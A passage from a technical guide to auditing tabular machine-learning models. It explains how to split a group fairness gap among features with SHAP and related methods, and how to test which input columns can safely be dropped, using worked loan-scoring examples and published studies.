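Begley and colleagues also extend the method to conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who match on certain "resolving" variables, those the auditor considers a fair basis for different treatment. Suppose she accepts the postcode flag, P, as one. Among people with P = 1, everyone has the same SHAP value for P, so its share is zero and Model B has no gap. Model A still has a gap of 0.20, all of it from G. Declaring P a resolving variable therefore clears Model B by definition, so the auditor needs a reason for that choice from outside the calculation.

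### Two experiments on census data

Begley and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Adult census table to predict incomes above $50,000, then split both its accuracy and its gap between men and women among the features. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and was also a major source of the gap. An auditor can compare the two contributions to decide which features to examine more closely, since a feature that adds much to the gap and little to accuracy is hard to justify.

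Next they trained a correction on top of the network to bring the gap close to zero. The corrected model's shares showed that marital status and several other features still pushed the groups apart, while sex and relationship status pushed them back together by almost the same amount. A gap near zero can thus be the sum of large shares with opposite signs.

In the second experiment, they tried to hide the network's use of sex by retraining it with a penalty on any change in the output when sex was flipped. Sex's share of the gap fell to zero, but the new model agreed with the old one on more than 98% of the data, and the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The shares of marital status and relationship status rose to make up the difference.

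Begley and colleagues conclude that a developer can manipulate individual shares but not their total, because the shares add up to the gap. This is an advantage over checking only the protected column's importance. An auditor who reads only the largest shares is less protected, since a developer could spread the same gap thinly over many columns.

### Retraining with a shuffled or missing column

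Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, measure how the gap changes when the model has to manage without a feature. Their occlusion score is the drop-and-retrain score with a measure of bias in place of the error:

score(j) = bias of a model trained without feature j − bias of the original model

The permutation score shuffles the feature's column instead of deleting it, then trains a new model on the shuffled data, whereas ordinary permutation importance keeps the old model. A negative score means bias falls without the feature, so the feature was adding to it.

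Retraining changes P's score for Model B if G is in the table. Suppose repayment follows Model B's scores. Shuffling P and rerunning the existing model removes the whole gap of 0.16. But if the lender retrains without P and keeps G, the new model gives G a weight of 0.16 and the gap stays at 0.16. P's occlusion score is therefore zero, even though the original model's entire gap came from P. The permutation score after retraining is also zero, because the shuffled column has no useful information for the new model. If G is not in the table, both scores are −0.16.

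Little and colleagues acknowledge that their permutation score can miss a feature's contribution when other features correlate with both it and the protected attribute. They suggest shuffling such features together. An auditor who wants to know which inputs contribute to the audited model's gap needs SHAP shares, because scores from retraining describe different models.

Both scores require training a new model for every feature, so Little and colleagues offer a shortcut for occlusion called minipatch learning. They train many small models, each on a random sample of rows and columns, and measure each model's bias on rows left out of its training sample. A feature's score is the average bias of the models trained without it minus the average bias of all the models. In their tests on real data, they used 2,000 models, each with 20% of the rows and 20% of the columns. Most models that lack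 a feature also lack any given stand-in for it, so the shortcut may give a proxy a larger score than full retraining would.

The first test of the scores used 1,000 simulated rows with ten features. Five of the features affected the outcome, and two of those five also had higher values in the protected group. With a random forest, both scores were strongly negative for those two, as they should be. But each of the two provided information about the outcome that no other feature did, so the simulation did not test the case in which the method fails on Model B.

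On the Adult data, which has 45,222 people and 96 columns after splitting categories into yes/no columns, being a husband had the most negative score. Weekly working hours added to the gap but also mattered for accuracy. The German credit data, with 1,000 people and 56 columns, showed less of this conflict. Loan length and loan amount helped accuracy without adding to the gap between men and women.

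### Splitting by group first, then by feature

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, borrow a method from research on income inequality. In the first stage, the players in the Shapley calculation are the groups. The quantity they share is a rate r, such as the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model identifies), divided by the rate of a random classifier:

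value(men) = ½ × [r(everyone) + r(men) − r(women)]

value(women) = ½ × [r(everyone) + r(women) − r(men)]

Subtracting the women's value from the men's leaves r(men) − r(women), the ordinary group gap on a different scale. The second stage divides each group's value among the features by measuring it with different subsets of features. A feature's share of the gap is its contribution to the men's value minus its contribution to the women's value.

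Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested this on the census income data with a combination of five classifiers and four features. The true positive rate was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 28 points. They also tried other rules for dividing the total, including the Equal Surplus value, which gives each feature what it contributes alone and divides the remainder equally. The table converts their results to percentage points of the true positive rate.

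| Feature | Share, Shapley value | Share, Equal Surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 40.9 |
| Weekly hours | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| Years of education | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |
| Total | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Age and working hours widened the gap under both rules, while education's share was not statistically significant under either. Marital status narrowed the gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it widened theirs. The two results are compatible because one study divided a gap in true positive rates and the other a gap in mean scores, and the models had different inputs. But "marital status drives the gender gap" means little without the measure and the list of features. The choice of rule also matters, since age's share almost doubles from one column to the other.

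The confidence intervals are the method's most useful addition. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues derive a formula for them and compare it with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the test data. The two almost always led to the same conclusions about significance. The formula took 8 minutes for all five rules they tried, while the bootstrap took well over an hour for each rule.

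They also argue that seeing each group's contribution helps in choosing a remedy. If a feature raises the acceptance rate of both groups but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If it helps men and harms women, reducing its role can help women. The distinction matters, but the table of group contributions doesn't show it reliably, because each group's value already has the other group's rate subtracted from it. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of actual positives, and a feature adds 0.4 to r for men and 0.1 for women. It then adds 0.25 for the two groups combined, so its contribution to the women's value is ½ × (0.25 + 0.1 − 0.4) = −0.025, and it appears to harm women although it helps them. An auditor interested in remedies should instead split each group's own rate among the features.

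As a check, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted the predictions with a standard method for achieving equalized odds and repeated the analysis. The gap fell to about 2 points, and neither the gap nor any feature's share of it was significant. The overall true positive rate also fell, from about 81% to 68%. Based on their published figures, the women's rate rose from about 60% to 66%, while the men's fell from 84% to 69%. Most of the improvement in the gap therefore came from the lower rate for men, which splitting the gap among the features would not show.

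### Equal attributions and equal outcomes

Mougan and colleagues prove that, when an auditor examines features one at a time, finding that every feature's SHAP values look the same in both groups does not imply that the outcomes are the same, nor does the reverse hold.

Their example is the original form of the two-column lending model from the discussion of combined proxies. The model is f = X1 − X2, and the protected group is everyone for whom X1 = X2. The four combinations of values are equally common, so each feature's SHAP value is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often in both groups, but the model's outputs differ between the groups.

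| X1 | X2 | In the protected group? | SHAP of X1 | SHAP of X2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The SHAP values always cancel in the protected group and always reinforce each other outside it. If a lender approves everyone with an output above 0.5, it approves half of the other applicants and nobody in the protected group.

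Conversely, outcomes can be equal even when individual features have nonzero shares of the gap. Suppose a lender uses the formula 0.2 + 0.2 × X1 + 0.2 × X2. Everyone with G = 1 has X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, and everyone else has the reverse. All applicants score 0.4, but the shares of the gap are +0.2 for X1 and −0.2 for X2. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls this kind of cancellation Yule's effect. Begley and colleagues' corrected network is a real model with the same pattern.

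Mougan and colleagues also prove that if the joint distribution of all the SHAP values is the same in both groups, then so is the distribution of the model's outputs. This is why their Equal Treatment test examines the SHAP values together.

The split by means is still valid despite the lemma. In the first example, both groups have a mean output of 0, and the method correctly shows that neither feature contributes to a gap in means. The result is misleading only if the auditor takes it to describe approvals. She can avoid this mistake by splitting the gap in decisions instead. The SHAP values of the 0/1 decision give X1 and X2 a share of −0.25 each, which add up to the true gap of −0.50.

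The shares in a split by means still add up exactly to the gap, and they show which features widen it and which narrow it. The auditor should report the positive and negative shares separately, because they can cancel out in the total.

### Subgroups in which a feature has unusual importance

A comparison of two large groups can miss a problem that affects, say, older women in one ethnic group. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for such cases automatically. For each feature, they look for the subgroup with the largest disparity:

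disparity = |mean attribution in the subgroup − mean attribution in the whole dataset|

In the motivating example, which comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, teachers steer bright students towards finance in the majority group and towards mathematics in a minority group. A model that selects finance students will find most of the bright students overall but miss those in the minority.

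Checking every subgroup is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes. Chang and colleagues define subgroups by a weighted sum of these attributes, which also lets them include age as a number, and find good candidates in repeated rounds:

1. Choose a feature and a permitted range of subgroup sizes, such as 1% to 5% of the data.
2. Train a classifier on the protected attributes to select people for whom the feature's attribution is unusually high.
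3. If the subgroup is too large or too small, adjust a penalty on its size and train again.
4. Repeat the search for unusually low attributions.
5. Keep the subgroup of a permitted size with the largest disparity, and measure the disparity again on fresh data.

They ran the search on four datasets, covering school grades, reoffending (COMPAS, with two outcomes), bank marketing and US census incomes. They used LIME, SHAP, the coefficients of linear regressions and, on one task, gradients. The table gives the largest disparities they found with SHAP. The last column lists the protected attributes with the most weight in defining each subgroup, though people without those attributes can also belong to it.

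| Data | Feature | Mean SHAP, everyone | Mean SHAP, subgroup | Subgroup size | Main defining attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% | Parents' status, urban home |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% | Asian-American |
| COMPAS, risk score | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% | Black or Asian-American |
| Bank marketing | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% | Marital status |
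| Census income | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% | Asian-American |

Ratios exaggerate differences in attribution between groups. Chang and colleagues report that, with LIME, age was 225 times more important in one census subgroup than in the whole population. But the overall mean is close to zero, partly because positive and negative attributions cancel, so almost any subgroup can produce a large ratio. The difference between the means is safer to report.

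In about half of the cases, searching combinations of attributes found a larger disparity than searching one attribute at a time. The subgroups also tended to have different outcomes. In the COMPAS subgroup from the second row of the table, the rate of predicted reoffending was 37 percentage points higher than in the data as a whole, and the false positive rate was 40 points higher. These figures need caution because the subgroup is small. COMPAS has 7,214 rows before cleaning, so 4% of a 20% test set is fewer than 60 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that standard fairness measures often flag noise in small groups like this one, and recommends Bayesian methods for them.

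In Chang and colleagues' most detailed case, the number of prior offences in COMPAS had much more influence on predictions for a subgroup of about 9% of the training data, made up largely of Native American and African American men. The model's accuracy was about 1% lower for this subgroup, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the disparity could also prompt research into whether police treat these men differently, which would distort the record of prior offences.

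They warn that a large disparity does not prove bias, since it can arise simply because the feature correlates with the attributes that define the subgroup. In Model B, for example, the mean SHAP value of P is 0.08 among people with G = 1 and 0 overall, a disparity of 0.08, although the model adds the same 0.2 for P = 1 in both groups.

The measure can also miss the unequal treatment it was designed to find. In Model C, a high income raises the score of people with G = 1 and lowers it for people with G = 0. But half of each group has a high income, so the mean SHAP value of income is zero in both groups and the measured disparity is zero. An auditor can detect the difference by comparing income's SHAP value across groups for people with the same income. A high income has a SHAP value of +0.10 when G = 1 and −0.10 when G = 0. In Model B, P = 1 has the same SHAP value in both groups.

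### What a share of the gap does not establish

A feature's share of a group gap shows how much it contributes to the gap in the model's predictions, but not why the feature differs between groups or whether it affects the real outcome. In a model trained on postcode and income, postcode can account for the whole gap whether repayment depends on postcode itself or only on group membership. To tell which, the auditor has to compare repayment rates across postcodes within each group.

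A large share does not establish legal fault either. The law may allow the lender to use the feature, as with the ability to lift heavy weights in the moving company's hiring model. The lender also cannot rely on a small share as a defence. In Model C, G has no share of the gap in mean scores, yet flipping G reverses every decision at a cut-off of 0.5.

The size of a feature's share also doesn't predict what would happen without the feature. In the example with X1 and X2, each feature has a share of −0.25 in the approval gap. If the lender set X1 to 1 for everyone, it would approve half of each group, and the whole gap of 0.50 would disappear. Setting X2 to 0 for everyone would have the same effect. Each share is half the size of that change because the gap depends on the two features together. Retraining without a feature makes the effect even harder to predict, because the new model can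 use another column in its place.

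## Finding inputs that can be dropped

In the second part of the audit, the auditor runs two separate searches for columns that the owner can remove. She finds unused inputs by running the existing model on altered rows. She has to train new models to find replaceable inputs, which the existing model relies on but a retrained one would not need.

The common shortcut of deleting the columns with the lowest mean absolute SHAP values can remove a column that affects the output, even when its score is zero. It can also keep a column that has a sizeable score but is replaceable.

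### A zero SHAP value on a column that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model with two inputs, where all the real data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first input, but that input's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the input's effect on the real data.

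A smaller example works the same way. Suppose a lender records savings and debt each as low, medium or high, and a quarter of applicants fall into each of four combinations. The table gives the model's score for every combination, with brackets around the scores for combinations that no applicant has.

| | Low savings | Medium savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |
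| Medium debt | 0.4 | (0.5) | 0.6 |
| High debt | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |

Among applicants with medium debt, those with low savings get 0.4 and those with high savings get 0.6, so savings affect the score. For an applicant with low savings, revealing her savings first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, because the calculation includes the bracketed scores of 0.8. Revealing her savings after her debt lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.4. The two changes cancel, so her SHAP value for savings is zero. For high savings the signs are reversed and the changes also cancel, and for medium savings both changes are zero. The mean absolute SHAP value of savings over all real applicants is therefore zero.

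Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their example with a linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs. The program holds the feature's SHAP values at zero on the real data and searches for outputs that make the model depend on the feature as much as possible. Ordinary training is unlikely to make the terms in these sums cancel exactly. But models often give odd outputs on unrealistic rows, and a partial cancellation is enough to push a useful column to the bottom of a ranking.

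### When a low score is safe

If the program must also hold the SHAP values at zero for the unrealistic combinations, it finds no counterexample, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that none exists. They define the extended support as every combination of values that each occur in their own column, including combinations that no real row has. A feature's marginal SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature there. Real applicants are part of the extended support, so the owner can safely drop a column whose SHAP values are zero throughout it.

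In the proof, a SHAP value is the average expected score with the feature revealed minus the average expected score without it. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the difference is always zero, the first cannot depend on it either. The first average includes the model's own output, from the case in which every feature is known, with a weight of 1/d for a model with d features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the other terms cannot cancel this one across the whole extended support, so the model's output cannot depend on the feature.

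Scores computed from real models are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It applies to models with outputs between 0 and 1, and to rows in which each column takes its values independently of the others. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP value on such rows is at most ε, there is a model that ignores the feature and satisfies:

mean squared difference from the original model < d² × ε

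One way to build such a model is to average the original model's scores over all values of the column. The proof also gives a tighter limit, which replaces ε with the mean squared SHAP value.

In the savings example, a quarter of the independent rows combine low or high savings with low or high debt. Savings have a SHAP value of 0.2 or −0.2 in those rows and 0 in the others. The mean absolute value is 0.05, so the model's dependence on savings is now visible. The theorem limits the squared difference to 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the tighter version limits it to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The best model without savings predicts 0.5 for everyone, and its actual squared difference is 0.025.

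The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of columns grows. For a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, d² is 99,225. To guarantee that the score typically changes by no more than 0.1 (root mean square), the mean absolute SHAP value would have to be below about one ten-millionth. With the tighter version, the root mean square SHAP value would have to be below 0.0003. The limit is also an average over independent rows, so it can understate the change for real applicants if their combinations of values are rare among those rows.

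A third theorem covers KernelSHAP, the sampling method that most auditors of black-box models use. Its limit is:

mean squared difference < d² × (ε + η)

Here ε is the mean absolute KernelSHAP value, and η measures how far this sample's average scores are from their limits with unlimited data. The result holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly. But d² multiplies η as well, so in a wide table a small sampling error is enough to make the guarantee useless.

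Auditors can apply the remedy without changing any software:

1. Shuffle every column of the data separately, so that each keeps its values but loses its connection with the others.
2. Compute SHAP or KernelSHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled data as the background too.
3. Average the absolute values for each column.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend this as a first choice for eliminating features, and say better methods exist. They wanted to give a common practice a sound basis. In the scientific papers they reviewed, researchers mostly used mean absolute SHAP values to choose which features to discuss, and were cautious about using them to remove any.

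### The freeze test

The freeze test measures the effect of losing a column directly:

1. Choose a fixed value that is common in the column, such as the median or the most frequent category.
2. Enter it in every row and run the existing model.
3. Record the average change in score, the largest change and the number of decisions that changed.
4. If anything changed, try other fixed values.
5. Repeat the test on rows in which every column has been shuffled separately.

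If setting the input to one fixed value changes no scores, the owner can keep the model and enter that value for everyone. The test takes one extra model run per row and does not involve the factor of d². In the savings example, setting savings to "medium" changes half of the applicants' scores by 0.1, even though the SHAP values for the same applicants are all zero.

The last two steps guard against different mistakes. Suppose that the table holds P′, an exact copy of the postcode flag P, and the model is:

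score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × (the larger of P and P′)

Freezing P′ at 1 raises the score of everyone with P = 0, which makes P′ look necessary. On real rows, freezing P′ at 0 changes nothing, because P still has the right value, and freezing P at 0 changes nothing either. Both columns therefore look unused, but freezing them both at 0 would lower half of the scores by 0.2. Testing on shuffled rows reveals the problem, because some have P = 0 and P′ = 1, and their scores fall when P′ is frozen at 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a model ignores each of two columns over the whole extended support, it also ignores the pair. A column that passes on real rows but fails on shuffled ones can still be dropped, but the auditor then has to test the remaining columns again.

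A sample cannot rule out an effect on people it does not include. If changing a column alters none of the scores of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that the column affects fewer than about 0.1% of applicants. With access to the model's code, she can sometimes prove that the column has no effect, since a boosted-tree model cannot depend on a column that none of its trees split on. Such a proof is not always practical. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows that detecting whether a feature is useful anywhere is computationally intractable for some types of model, although it gives efficient algorithms for decision trees.

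### Replaceable inputs

A replaceable column can fail the freeze test by a wide margin. A fourth loan model divides the weight of the postcode flag between the two copies:

Model D: score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.1 × P + 0.1 × P′

For real applicants, Model D gives exactly the same scores as Model B. The table shows the results of different measures for P′ alone and for both copies. Repayment follows the scores, as before, and the lender has no G column.

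| Measure | P′ alone | P and P′ together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Change in each score when frozen at the mean | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rise in squared error when shuffled | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Rise in squared error when dropped and retrained | 0 | 0.01 |

The existing model relies on P′, so the lender cannot just enter a constant in its place. But if the lender retrains without P′, the new model gives P a weight of 0.2 and every prediction stays the same. Dropping both copies reduces accuracy as much as dropping P from Model B does.

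The more copies there are, the less important each one looks. With ten copies sharing the weight equally, each would have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.01. Shuffling one would raise the error by 0.0002, a hundredth of the effect of shuffling P in Model B. An owner who deleted every column below a threshold could remove all ten at once and lose the information they share.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, gives an example with real data. A random forest reaches about 97% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset, yet permutation importance shows none of its features as important. The features are so closely correlated that the forest can do without any single one.

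Dropping one column at a time has a similar weakness, even when the copies are imperfect. *TempShap* (2026) tested two equally noisy copies of one signal. Leaving out one at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value, because the remaining copy partly replaced the missing one. When the correlation between the two fell to 0.20, the underestimate disappeared.

### Replacing the average with a minimum

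Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for finding redundant features because they average over the orders in which features can be added. A feature that adds nothing once the others are known still gets credit for the orders in which it comes early. In their example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each link. X1 could be a borrower's financial position two years ago, X2 her position last year and X3 her position today. The table shows how much of the outcome's variance each feature explains when it is added to the ones before it.

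| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other two inputs add nothing once X3 is known, so a model trained on X3 alone predicts as well as one trained on all three. This redundancy shows up in the minimum but not in the averages of 2/6 and 5/6.

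The minimum rule depends on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined, which is also when its drop-and-retrain (LOCO) score is zero. In theory, the two methods therefore find the same redundant features. In practice, MinShap has the advantage of using estimates from many feature orders instead of one.

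Null monotonicity can fail in the cases that matter most to a bias audit. Suppose repayment follows Model C, in which a high income raises the score if G = 1 and lowers it if G = 0. G alone does not help predict repayment, but G and income together do. The minimum for G is zero, so G wrongly counts as redundant under the rule. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that no relationships in the data cancel out exactly and that the outcome does not influence any feature.

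Exact copies cause a different problem. In Model D, each copy adds nothing once the other is included, so both have a minimum of zero, and an owner who removed every feature with a minimum of zero would lose both. The rule gives the smallest adequate set of features only if that set is unique, and here it isn't, because either copy would do.

With real data, the minimum is an estimate, so Zheng and Raskutti keep a feature only if its minimum is at least about 2.4 standard errors above zero when testing at the 5% level. They ran 100 simulations of each of four outcomes, using boosted trees, 3,000 rows, 20 features and 50 random orders. LOCO kept too many irrelevant features. The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which tests whether a feature and the outcome remain correlated after accounting for the other features, missed too many relevant ones. Lasso, a linear method that shrinks weights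 to zero, worked relatively well only for the linear outcome. MinShap was more accurate than all three.

The next table shows how consistent the selections were. Each figure is the average overlap between the features selected in two simulations, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical selections). The third column uses "stability selection", which repeats LOCO on random halves of the data and keeps the features selected most often.

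| Outcome | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO, repeated | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Conditional | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Repeated LOCO also matched MinShap's accuracy on three of the four outcomes, although it took much longer. Much of LOCO's poor performance therefore came from relying on a single run. An auditor who already uses drop-and-retrain scores can get most of MinShap's benefit in accuracy by repeating the runs.

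The results on real data were mixed. On a table of 1,599 red wines, MinShap and LOCO, each used with boosted trees, most often selected the same four of 11 features, and MinShap's choices varied less between subsets of the data. On California house prices, with a random forest, MinShap typically kept three of eight features, while LOCO kept seven. The squared error was 0.346 with MinShap and 0.320 with LOCO, so MinShap had discarded useful information.

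A nonsignificant test result is only weak evidence that a column can be removed safely. MinShap treats a feature as redundant unless there is strong evidence that it matters. Small datasets rarely provide such evidence, so useful features look redundant. In Zheng and Raskutti's simulations, LOCO and GCM did better than MinShap in small samples, and MinShap also lost accuracy as the share of relevant features grew. For these cases, they suggest a less strict rule that requires a feature to contribute in most orders rather than all.

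### Boruta and shadow features

An auditor also needs to know how high an importance score a useless column could reach by chance. Boruta, a widely used selection method, answers this by adding useless columns on purpose. Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, describe the approach, which works as follows:

1. Add a shuffled copy, or shadow, of every column. It has the same values but no connection with the outcome.
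2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow columns, and compute their importance.
3. Give each real column a hit if it scored higher than the best shadow.
4. Repeat with newly shuffled shadows and count the hits.
5. Confirm columns with significantly more hits than half of the rounds, and reject those with significantly fewer.
6. Stop when every column has a verdict or the rounds run out. Columns without a verdict remain tentative.

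*Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013) gives the default significance level as 1%. For a single column, 16 hits in 20 rounds is enough, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads only 0.6% of the time. Testing many columns requires a stricter level. A Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with ten columns, each column needs 18 hits.

Boruta is designed to keep redundant columns. Kursa and Rudnicki distinguish strongly relevant features, whose removal alone makes an ideal classifier worse, from weakly relevant ones, which help only when certain others are missing, and Boruta is designed to find both. For Model D, it should confirm income, P and P′. With enough data it should also confirm G, if the table includes it, because G helps predict repayment in any tree that has neither copy of the postcode flag available. However, Model D does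 not use G. Boruta trains a new forest on the data, so its confirmation of a feature does not show that the model under audit uses that feature.

A rejection is more useful for removing columns, because it suggests the column carries no information about the outcome. The existing model might still use the column, so the owner has to retrain or run the freeze test before deleting it.

Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta by adding columns of random noise to four real datasets. On the German credit data, Boruta wrongly confirmed about two noise columns as relevant when the table had 125 columns and about six when it had 2,000. It also found fewer of the original features as the number of noise columns grew. On the other three datasets, it kept finding all the original features. An auditor using Boruta on a wide credit table should therefore expect it to confirm some irrelevant columns and miss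 some relevant ones.

Boruta's settings also affect how many features it confirms. On gene data from 38 leukaemia patients, it confirmed 82 genes with 500 trees and 261 with 100,000. Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, tested the advice in BorutaPy, a popular Python version, to limit trees to a depth of 3 to 7. On data covering 33 cancer types, Boruta confirmed 472 genes with trees of depth 5 and 1,659 with unlimited trees. This difference was far larger than the one between two random seeds. On data with only five classes, limiting depth made little difference because unlimited trees were already much shallower.

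A loan table with two outcomes is probably closer to the second case. Even so, Chowdhury and Kamal's advice to leave the depth unlimited is sensible, since it did not reduce accuracy in either task. Their comparison with random seeds is also worth copying, because a new setting's effect on the selection means little if a new seed changes the selection at least as much.

Some facts take up several columns. Employment status, for example, may be stored as one yes/no column per category. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) shuffles such columns together to keep the shadows realistic, and confirms or rejects them together so that one category isn't confirmed while another is rejected.

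### Separating replaceable from irreplaceable columns

*Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies* (Pfannschmidt and Hammer, 2020) adds a second stage to Boruta. After Boruta removes the irrelevant columns, this stage drops candidates from the rest one at a time and retrains the model. It classifies a column as irreplaceable if dropping it clearly raises the error, and the other relevant columns as replaceable.

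Random forests vary from one training run to the next, so some rise in error is normal. To measure this variation, Pfannschmidt and Hammer retrain the forest about 50 times on all the relevant columns plus one shuffled column, which adds no information. They then calculate a range of normal errors:

mean error ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

n is the number of runs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how strict the test is.

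Suppose the mean error in 50 runs is 0.2000, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. For a 95% range, t is 2.01 and the upper limit is 0.2008. Retraining Model D without P′ gives an error of 0.2000, so P′ is replaceable. Retraining without both copies gives 0.2100, or 0.2036 if G is in the table, and both are well above the limit. Pfannschmidt and Hammer used a much wider range, with a limit more than five standard deviations from the mean. A wider range makes more columns look replaceable, and wrongly calling a column replaceable is the riskier error when the aim is to delete columns.

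On simulated data with a linear boundary between the classes, 98% of the columns labelled replaceable really were. On harder, non-linear data, only 46% were. A "replaceable" label is therefore a reason to test a column further, but is not enough on its own to justify deleting it.

### A removal procedure

These methods can be combined into one procedure:

1. Set aside some rows for a final check, and do not use them to choose columns.
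2. Remove unused inputs with the freeze test.
3. Group the remaining columns that carry similar information.
4. Screen the groups by importance to decide which columns to try first.
5. Drop one column and retrain with the same settings and several random seeds.
6. Compare the error and the individual predictions with those of models retrained on the full table.
7. If both changes are acceptable, leave the column out and recompute the scores before trying the next. Otherwise, put it back.
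8. Drop each remaining group as a whole, to learn what its shared information is worth.
9. Test the final model once on the rows set aside in step 1.

For the third step, the auditor can follow scikit-learn's suggestion to cluster the columns by Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values, choose a cut-off for what counts as one group, and keep one column from each group. Correlations between pairs can miss redundancy that involves several columns. If total debt is the sum of two independent and equally variable debts, its correlation with each is only 0.71, although the two debts determine it completely. The auditor should also check how well the other columns together predict each one.

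Summing SHAP values within a group gives only a rough ranking for the fourth step. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) added two redundant columns and two noise columns to a table with two useful ones, then retrained a neural network. Summing the SHAP values of the original and extra columns did not recover the values from the first model. They suggest examining, and possibly removing, any feature that scores below a noise column. Like the scores of Boruta's shadow features, the noise column's score serves as a threshold in the ranking, but an auditor should still confirm the removal by retraining.

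Relying on a ranking can also leave redundant columns in the model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) takes the top 25 features by SHAP value and removes the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, but keeps all of the top ten. It reports that removing a top-ten feature often made the model worse. This is a reasonable default, but it would keep two exact copies if both ranked in the top ten. Retraining without one of them would show whether it can be dropped.

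The seventh step prevents the owner from deleting both copies in Model D. After P′ is removed, P has a weight of 0.2 and a drop-and-retrain score of 0.01, so it no longer looks replaceable. The scores don't show which copy to keep, so the owner can choose the one that is cheaper to collect or easier to justify to an applicant.

### Choosing how much change to accept

Before seeing the results, the owner should decide on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and make sure the test set is large enough to detect it. Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.005 in squared error. In the loan example, dropping both postcode flags without G raises the error by 0.01, but with 200 test rows the standard error of this estimate is about 0.006. The owner could easily measure a rise below 0.005 and delete columns that matter. With 10,000 rows the standard error is about 0.0009, so the loss is clear. The owner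 should drop a column only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise in error is below the limit.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same while its scores for some people change a lot. Suppose the lender removes both postcode flags from Model D, but G is in the table. As with Model B, the retrained model relies on G instead. The error rises by less than 2%, but scores move by 0.18 for the 10% of applicants whose flag does not match their group. With a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves 25% of applicants both before and after the change, but the decision is reversed for 5% of all applicants, half of whom lose an approval and half of whom gain one.

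Retraining also changes some scores when the columns stay the same. The auditor can measure this by training the full model with several random seeds and comparing the predictions for each applicant. If dropping a column changes no more scores or decisions than a new seed does, the column is replaceable for individual applicants as well as on average.

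## Removing a flagged feature and measuring what changes

A feature that accounts for a large share of the gap between groups is an obvious candidate for removal. After retraining, the model can use another feature in its place, so the auditor has to measure the gap again.

For Model B, the result depends on which other columns are in the table. The figures below assume that repayment follows Model B's scores and that the lender approves everyone above 0.65, which in Model B selects the same people as a cut-off of 0.7.

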